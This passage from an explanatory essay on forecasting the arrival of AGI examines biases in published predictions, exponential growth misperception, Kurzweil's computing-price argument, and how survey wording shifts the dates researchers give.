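| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on few predictions. They are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. Still, the groups seem to differ. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

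That difference may be a selection effect, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so it doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) lists this among the few plausible biases, and gives a guess that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group can shift the median by around two decades. The optimists may also have been right. The 2026 Metaculus forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to 2030 depending on the definition, earlier than even the AGI researchers' median.

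### Who publishes a date

Someone who expects AI in fifteen years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in eighty, so people who publish predictions aren't a random sample of those who have an opinion. Most early AI publications gave no date.

The familiar claim that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic describes a few people who published dates, not the profession as it was in 1972. Donald Michie, an AI researcher, reported a poll from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) gives the median answer as fifty years, which meant 2022. By contrast, the six individual predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' edited data were all for AI in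 less than thirty years. Armstrong's rules counted a whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single remark by Minsky.

The poll has limits. It seems to have offered only about five answers, so people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The respondents had also seen 16 years of slow progress since the field's founding conference. AGI had not arrived by 2022, so more than half of them predicted it too early. But if AGI arrives in 2030, the median respondent's 50-year forecast will have been eight years too early.

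Later surveys show a smaller gap. AI Impacts compared seven of them with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys had later dates than the statements and the rest had roughly the same dates, which suggests that published dates tend to be up to a decade early. For AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in a series of interviews. AGI researchers showed almost no difference. These comparisons are rough because the groups are hard to match and some of the surveys were taken at meetings of AGI enthusiasts.

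The search for predictions introduced another bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of AI Impacts' 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI commissioned the search and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. People with other contacts, in machine learning for example, might have found quite different predictions, so a pattern in this collection may be specific to one social network.

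### Always twenty years away

Of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. This count doesn't depend on who is considered an expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar distribution of waiting times. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make forecasters' work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

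But a wait that never gets shorter does not prove bias. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, at a constant rate of 3.5% a year. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

e^(−0.035t)

The median wait is the value of t at which this probability equals one half:

t = ln 2 / 0.035 ≈ 0.693 / 0.035 ≈ 19.8 years

The starting year doesn't appear in the formula, so a forecaster with this view would have predicted 1980 when asked in 1960, 2000 when asked in 1980, and 2020 when asked in 2000. Each answer would have followed correctly from the same belief. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has survived for a century is no closer to decaying than one formed this morning.

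This defence ignores what the forecaster should learn as years pass without AGI. At a rate of 3.5% a year, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2020 without AGI is only 12%, so its absence is evidence that the rate was lower. Someone who in 1960 thought the rate was equally likely to be 3.5% or 0.5% would have expected a median wait of about 45 years. By 2020, the probability of the higher rate would have fallen to 14%, and the median wait would have grown to about 110 years. To still expect a 45-year wait, this person would have needed signs of progress strong enough to offset the delay. Such signs may well have existed, since computers improved enormously. An unchanging forecast of "twenty years" can therefore come from bias or from sensible reasoning, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

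The joke that AI is always twenty years away doesn't match the forecasts well. The median in the 1972 poll was fifty years, Grace reports that most later surveys, up to 2015, gave thirty to forty, and the Metaculus medians are now less than four years away. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power, not from the commercial excitement about AI in the 1980s.

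### Vivid stories and convenient conclusions

The evidence for other alleged biases comes from experiments that had nothing to do with AI. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. Yudkowsky describes a test on professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* the same break in relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group gave significantly higher probabilities. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

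Detailed scenarios of superintelligence carry the same risk. A month-by-month account of how AI automates its own development may convince readers because each event explains the next, although every added event makes the account less probable. Yudkowsky warns that reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. If an argument that a technology is safe depends on five separate safeguards all working, listeners should worry more than if it depended on only one of them.

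People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which would make a long chain of steps to superintelligence look too likely. They tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, which would make AGI look too unlikely if it could be reached by several routes. We can't tell from psychology alone which error is larger in AI forecasts.

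People tend to demand stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike than for conclusions they like. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, politically knowledgeable students did this more, because they had more arguments to use against unwelcome evidence. Knowing about AI might likewise make forecasters better at defending whatever date they prefer, but these studies did not test that.

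AI companies have an incentive to predict early dates for AGI, which can attract investors and staff. Critics often suspect them of doing this, but the incentive doesn't show that anyone's forecast is insincere or wrong. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join these companies, so their employees would give early dates even if money had no influence on them. The companies may also have reasons to sound cautious, for example if early dates might lead to stricter regulation. A better test of their forecasts is how accurate their leaders' past predictions have been.

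Concerns about money and reputation have made AI researchers cautious in the past. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men met at Lake Como to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity, and decided that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to the researchers' funding. By 1984, senior researchers were publicly warning colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to disaster for the field, which they called an "AI winter". Researchers who remembered the early failures had good reason to avoid predicting any date.

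Sceptics may also tend to expect life to go on as before. Yudkowsky cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Someone who has lived through several waves of excitement about AI might likewise assume that the next one will change no more than the last. The journalist Dylan Matthews describes making roughly this mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*, where he admits to having thought that people who staked their careers on AI about a decade earlier were making a pretty bad bet. His recollection doesn't show how common the error is. To measure that, researchers would have to ask sceptics for probabilities on near-term milestones and see whether AI reached them more often than the sceptics expected.

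## Why people misjudge exponential growth, and whether charts correct it

Suppose a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in a year. Ten years from the start, it will have reached 11 if it keeps gaining 1 a year, or 1,024 if it keeps doubling. The first two measurements fit both patterns, so telling them apart takes a third, which a year later would be near 3 or near 4. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor, even when the data make that factor clear. Researchers have measured it since 1975, mostly in students and the general public, not in people who forecast AI.

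### What people do with a growing series

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the first published experiment on how people judge exponential growth. They showed people a few years of a growing series and asked for an intuitive guess at a later value. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives a typical series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer for 1980 is 22,026.

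Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the guesses. If a series grows as e^(bx), where x counts the years and b sets the speed, people answer as if it grew as

(α × e^(βb))^x

Here α is a general willingness to name large numbers, typically 1 or slightly more, and β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, someone who sees the numbers above multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and expects about 400 in 1980. Someone who sees the graph expects about 180. Both guesses are lower than a straight-line projection, since repeating the last year's increase of 93 each year would give 613.

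An ordinary graph made the error worse, and more data did not help. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth divided into three, five or seven numbers. For example, some saw 3, 20, 148, and others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, probably because people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller in a finely divided series.

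Inverting the series so that the numbers fell did help. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar asked students to extrapolate falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the right answer was 3. The best quarter answered correctly, and the median student took more than half of the exponent into account. They suggested publishing land per person instead of population. The equivalent for AI would be the falling price of a fixed amount of computing.

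Economists later found signs of the same error in household debts. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions. Money that grows at a rate i for t periods really grows by a factor of (1 + i)^t. In their formula, people perceive

(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

where θ is the size of the bias. With θ at one half, ten doublings look like five, and a person expects 32 instead of 1,024. Their data came from American surveys of 1977 and 1983, which asked what a $1,000 purchase would cost to repay in twelve instalments and what interest rate that implied. When the payments implied a rate of 50%, the typical consumer guessed about thirty points too low, according to Stango and Zinman, in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than similar households, which doesn't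 prove that the bias was the cause.

Both formulas imply that people go wrong from the very first period, before any compounding. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested a representative American sample and found that three quarters got the one-period question exactly right. They therefore proposed a formula in which only a share a of the growth compounds:

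(1 + ai)^t + (1 − a)it

A person with an a of 1 sees the growth correctly, while a person with an a of 0 adds the same amount every period and gets 11 in the opening example. About a third of the sample were at 0. The median was 0.6, which gives 114 instead of 1,024. Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accuracy, and participants answered online, so they could use a calculator or ask a friend. Neither age nor education made a difference.

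### Attempts at correction

Levy and Tasoff also tried a graphical aid, which had no effect. Stating growth as a doubling time has worked better. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, subjects estimated the spread of a disease that would reach nearly a million cases. Among those told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% gave biased answers, and the median guess was 15,000. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, 67% gave biased answers, and the median guess was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the correct number.

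Another remedy is a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended linear trends precisely, and both a logarithmic axis and knowledge of mathematics reduced their error on exponential ones. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, who estimated the growth of an epidemic, underestimated it most when the axes were ordinary and the epidemic was already well advanced. Some of their guesses from logarithmic axes came close to the target.

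Other studies have disagreed about whether linear or logarithmic axes mislead people more. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that each can mislead, but in different settings. They also found that people with more mathematical education learned more from a short lesson. A logarithmic chart could mislead because a rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes up the same space as a rise from 1 to 1,000, so a reader who forgets the scale sees a gentle slope where the absolute numbers are growing rapidly.

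The bias also affects what people believe has already happened, so their forecasts start from wrong numbers. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

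People rarely notice when they misjudge exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers. A calculator can prevent arithmetic errors, but it can't help someone who doesn't see what to calculate. Comparing two growth rates seems even harder. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, subjects forecast the number of cases in a fast epidemic and a slow one, and estimated how many cases the slowdown would prevent. Even when shown doubling times, 76% of the subjects in one comparison gave an estimate smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

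The extrapolation experiments had a right answer because the experimenters had decided that the growth would continue. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the later value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", but real epidemics end. Someone who forecasts that a doubling quantity will reach 300 in year ten instead of 1,024 may have failed to compound, or may have compounded correctly and expected a slowdown. The experiments show that people often fail to compound, but they can't show that expecting a slowdown in AI is a mistake.

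### How Kurzweil gets from curves to dates

Ray Kurzweil has built a theory of history around this bias. He contrasts the "intuitive linear view", in which people assume that change will continue at its current pace, with the "historical exponential view", which he considers correct and in which the pace keeps rising. He attributes this rise to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. In a 2001 essay he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The figure fits a pace that doubles every decade. If the first decade brings 20 years' worth of progress and each later decade brings twice as much as the one before, the total for the century is 20,460 years.

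Kurzweil predicts more than exponential growth, because he expects the growth rate itself to rise. An essay that readers debated on the economics blog Econlib (2005) illustrated the linear view with a person who expects productivity to keep growing at 1.6% a year, as it had in the United States from 1960 to 1992. But steady growth of 1.6% a year is already exponential, so this person and Kurzweil disagree about whether the rate will rise. No experiment on compounding supports Kurzweil's belief that it will.

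Kurzweil's dates come from a narrower curve, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Plotted on a logarithmic axis from 1900 onwards, computing per dollar bends upwards. By Kurzweil's figures it doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the end.
2. Matching a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations a second.
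3. The curve reaches that level for $1,000 around 2020.
4. Software takes longer, because engineers must first learn from the brain how intelligence works. Human-level AI arrives in 2029.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second, so a trillion dollars buys 10^35. Ten billion human brains together manage 10^26. The machines built in a single year are then a billion times more powerful than all of humanity, and Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045.

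These dates depend little on the estimate in step 2. If matching a brain takes a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, yearly doubling makes up the difference in ten years. The doubling time matters far more. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 takes about 33 doublings, so doing it between 2020 and 2045 requires a doubling every nine months. If each doubling took two years, the same growth would take 66 years, and the singularity would move to 2086.

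The curve doesn't cover step 4. The price of computing gives no information about how long it takes to discover how intelligence works, so the 2029 date rests on Kurzweil's judgement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make a similar complaint about the wider theory in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The theory treats biological evolution, technology and computing as examples of a single trend, and its main support is Kurzweil's own expertise.

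They also propose testing trends that nobody can explain by asking whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test, because it is hard to think of an accident that would have broken it as long as technological civilisation, and perhaps free markets, survived. A trend that includes biological evolution looks more fragile, since a different asteroid could have moved its milestones by millions of years.

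### How his predictions turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions about 2009 that were specific enough to grade. It correctly predicted the spread of short-range wireless links between devices, but wrongly predicted that people would produce most text by dictating to computers. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues rated a little over 40% of the predictions true or weakly true. The researchers considered this "surprisingly good", which is reasonable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded odd in 1999.

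Kurzweil graded his own predictions much more generously. In 2010 he counted 127 of 147, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues called his self-assessment very inaccurate and thought it cast some doubt on his later predictions. A forecaster who counts misses as hits gets no useful feedback from them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated his assessment with the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them false.

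The predictions were less accurate the further ahead they reached, which is a poor sign for the 2045 prediction. The 2029 date for human-level AI has held up much better. It looked extreme in 1999, but it now lies between Metaculus's 2026 medians for weak and strict versions of AGI. If it comes true, it will be only one success, and it won't show that the argument from computing prices was sound, because that argument left out the time needed for software.

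### Is the curve really exponential?

In 2002, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the history of the chip industry did not show a steady exponential. People had stated Moore's law with several different doubling times and had switched between transistor counts, processor speed and price as it suited them. Chips had also improved faster in some periods than in others. Kurzweil replied that such uneven growth is still exponential, and that the measure that matters is computing per dollar, not the number of transistors on a chip.

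Kurzweil had a better argument than Tuomi about the general shape of the growth. Computing improved by factors of thousands and then millions, which no straight line can fit. But Tuomi's point matters for predicting a date, because a doubling time that drifts between one year and two moves Kurzweil's singularity by decades.

Theodore Modis, a physicist, objected that growth in nature meets limits, so it follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in evolution and history as evidence of acceleration, but Modis thought they fitted an S-curve that was already about halfway up. The table compares pure doubling with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100.

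| Year | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

For the first three years, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between exponential growth and growth that levels off, but by year ten the exponential forecast would be eleven times too high. Someone with data from only the early years can't find the ceiling from the curve alone and needs outside knowledge of the limit, such as the physics of chips or the money available to build them.

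Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as happened when computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A reader on Econlib doubted this in 2005. Aircraft had gone from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 747 in 65 years and had changed little since, and he expected chips to follow the same pattern, noting that Intel had failed to get a processor to 4 gigahertz. He was right about processor speeds, which levelled off at about that time, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more processors on each chip. Kurzweil's theory predicts this kind of handover, but aviation shows that a new technology doesn't always take over when an old one levels off.

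The outcome of such disputes depends heavily on what people plot. Charts of computing per dollar and output per worker can both be accurate yet give opposite impressions of how fast the world is changing. The Econlib blogger reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too, which implied growth of 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. American productivity grew far more slowly than that in both decades. The figures were the blogger's inference, not Kurzweil's forecast, and the economist Barkley Rosser explained in the comments that the inference might fail because, if research has diminishing returns, more and more innovation can go into the same modest gains.

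Lists of historical milestones are the weakest data to plot. People know more about the recent past and consider more of it important, so almost any list they make will show milestones coming closer together.

### The same mistake on test scores

A score on an AI test can't go above 100%, so here everyone knows where the ceiling is. That makes it possible to allow for the S-curve by converting scores into log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

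ln(p / (1 − p))

If a score follows an S-curve like the one in the table, its log-odds rise in a straight line. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% measures 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% measures 0.81, so they are nearly the same amount of progress. A rise from 10% to 12% adds the same two points as the rise from 2% to 4% but measures only 0.20. The scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 80% to 90% also measures 0.81.

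Suppose that AI systems scored 2% on a hard test last year and 4% this year. A forecaster who adds two points a year expects 14% in five years. One who adds 0.71 in log-odds each year expects about 60%. The first forecaster is assuming that progress is about to slow sharply, even though the forecast feels cautious.

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI test scores largely to two causes. He had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is proportionally the same as one from 10% to 20%. He also could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is one person's account of his own reasoning, but it distinguishes misreading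 a curve from reasonably doubting whether it will continue, which critics of slow forecasts often confuse.

Log-odds also have weaknesses. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between 2% and 4% is two questions, which could easily be luck, but on a log-odds scale it looks like a year of progress. Scores also don't have to climb steadily in log-odds. If half the questions on a test are easy and the other half need an ability that AI lacks, scores will rise quickly to 50% and then stall.

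## How the wording of a survey question changes the forecast

When surveyors ask AI researchers how soon machines will outdo people, changing the wording can shift the answer by decades. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest round had 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, summarises the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even so, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, which Todd cites as an example of how few people foresaw AI's progress in the subject. The effects of wording are easiest to follow in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and whose raw answers another researcher later reanalysed.

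### From three numbers to a headline date

AI Impacts surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences, receiving 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it added four more venues and invited about 20,000 people, offering $50 for a completed survey. About 15% responded. The response rate was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey.

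Low response rates bias the forecast if people who expect AI soon are keener to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which should have limited this bias. One bias the surveyors could measure makes the forecast dates too late. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected machines to surpass people 11 years earlier than the others did.

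Each respondent answers a question about timing with three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The surveyors fit a smooth curve to the three points, which gives that person's implied probability that the event will happen by each year. They average these probabilities across respondents for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

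Fitting curves to the survey answers can distort individual forecasts, but it has little effect on the group's forecast. The surveyors use a gamma distribution, a type of curve that can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) replaced these curves with ones that passed through all three points, and the group's forecast hardly changed.

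The choice of mean or median makes a much bigger difference. If three people put the chance of something at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. The surveyors use the mean, so a confident minority can raise the probabilities for early years, and a doubtful minority can keep them down for later years. For the automation of every occupation, their method gives a 20% chance by 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843, because so many respondents' probabilities stay close to zero for centuries. Adamczewski used the median instead, mainly for convenience, and had very little confidence that it was better. Taking the mean of the years would be useless because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for when every occupation would have a 50% chance of being automatable was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

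### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks every timing question in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent one version. Half name the year in which a milestone will have a given chance of being feasible, and half give the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. A person with a settled view should give matching answers either way. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

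| Question | Machines better than people at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%? | 5 | 40 |
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| How many years until the chance is 90%? | 50 | 100 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

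Researchers asked for a year typically gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically said 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. In the pooled forecasts, the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years when the question asked for a year and 34 years when it asked for a probability, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

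The same gap had appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in questions about single occupations. Among researchers who gave a probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median was 50%. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

The numbers in the questions may be part of the cause. Asking about 40 or 50 years from now may make such a long wait seem reasonable, while asking when the chance will be 10% may lead people to think of a date quite soon. This explanation is a guess, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which wording is more accurate. They give both equal weight, so the published date of 2047 for machines that are better at every task is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057, and the true date could fall outside that range.

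### Every task or every occupation

The largest discrepancy in the 2023 survey came from two descriptions of what looks like the same achievement. Some respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered one about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

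Both the size and the direction of the 69-year gap are odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should already be able to do every occupation. The full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

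Differences in the instructions might explain some of this gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a world war might have given a later date for occupations. But in the pooled forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being better at every task by 2047 if science continued, and the automation of every occupation had less than a 20% chance by that year. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to think it more than 60% likely that something would seriously disrupt science before 2047, because a 40% chance of avoiding disruption multiplied by 50% already makes 20%.

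Respondents also answered the occupation question just after forecasting when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first probably makes people forecast a later date. It could also make the forecast more careful, since AI can't do every task until it can do the hardest one, and people who haven't been prompted may picture an ordinary task. In the same survey, the forecast for an even chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was 27 years away, three years later than the forecast for AI being better than people at every task. This suggests that "every task" didn't bring the hardest tasks to mind, although the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could outdo mathematicians without solving the problems that have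 defeated them.

Respondents may have forecast 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations because they had two different events in mind. Grace and colleagues say that people who tested the questions may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may also have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. If so, both dates could be sensible forecasts, one for capable software and one for an economy without human labor, and the mistake would be to treat them as answers to the same question. The survey can't show whether this happened, because the definition, the warm-up and the assumption about disruption all changed together. Giving a random half of respondents the same warm-up before the task question would show how much of the gap came from the warm-up.

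Most readers hear only about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the task date, and one gave both. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the surveyors had already described their headline number as biased because it left out the occupation answers.

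Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But if the questions describe different events, the pooled forecast describes neither. He answers that the surveyors already pool responses from people asked for the probability by a given year with responses from people asked for the year matching a given probability, and that readers will remember a single number whatever the surveyors do. He would also publish the spread of opinion. For 2048, a quarter of the pooled respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

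### How far the date moved in a year

The forecast date for machines that are better than people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for occupations also moved between the last two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between those rounds, and many researchers presumably changed their minds. AI Impacts had also widened its pool of respondents but found that this made little difference. The mix of wordings was the same in both rounds, so wording can't account for the change either. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

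Forecasts of particular achievements moved much less. The two rounds had 32 narrower tasks in common, and their 50% dates came forward by one year on average, though eleven moved later. Part of the difference arises because a task expected in eight years can't come forward by thirteen. But answers to the broad question may also reflect researchers' general impression of how AI is going, which may shift more easily than their view of any one task. The 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings within the 2023 round, so someone who compared a survey that asked for years with an earlier one that asked for probabilities could easily mistake the change of wording for a change of opinion.

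### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked respondents what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

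The share of the panel expected to choose rapid progress differs from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the two to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress answers 23%, and so might one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. Even if every expert reported an average over the possible outcomes, an answer of 23% would fit any probability from zero to nearly 46% that most of the panel chooses rapid progress. The probability approaches 46% if the only possible outcomes are that just over half the panel chooses it or that nobody does. If experts instead reported the single most likely share, their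 answers would fit almost any probability.

Bouchard raised this in November 2025. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the use of probabilities, arguing that forecasting a panel's later judgement is an established way to score questions that have no clear answer. Bouchard did not convince the institute that it had made an error, but a forum user called titotal then did. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same change to its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

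The correction did not address Bouchard's original complaint about the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. No scenario described progress nearly stopping. Murphy replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. But the options themselves can influence respondents, who may take the household robots in the slowest scenario as a hint about what to expect. Asking a second group the same question with a stagnation scenario added would show how strong that influence was.

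Bouchard also pointed to a more extreme case from the institute's own work, a 2023 survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. AI Impacts regards this as a single surprising result and notes that nobody knows which format gives better answers. The format probably affects timeline forecasts less, since they seldom involve such tiny probabilities.

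### The panel's definition of AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
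2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They also estimated the year this would happen, if it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

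Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. On the same condition, the experts' median forecasts also included a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, these forecasts imply a 20% chance by 2039, 50% by about 2057, and 60% by 2065.

This target looks easier than the one in AI Impacts' task question. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a human worker. Yet in 2026 the panel gave a later date than the 2047 that AI researchers had given in 2023. Some of the requirements do make the panel's event later, since a company has to sell the system and a majority of the panel has to be convinced, and the two groups also contain different people. Part of the difference may be another effect of wording, but the two surveys alone can't show how large that effect is.

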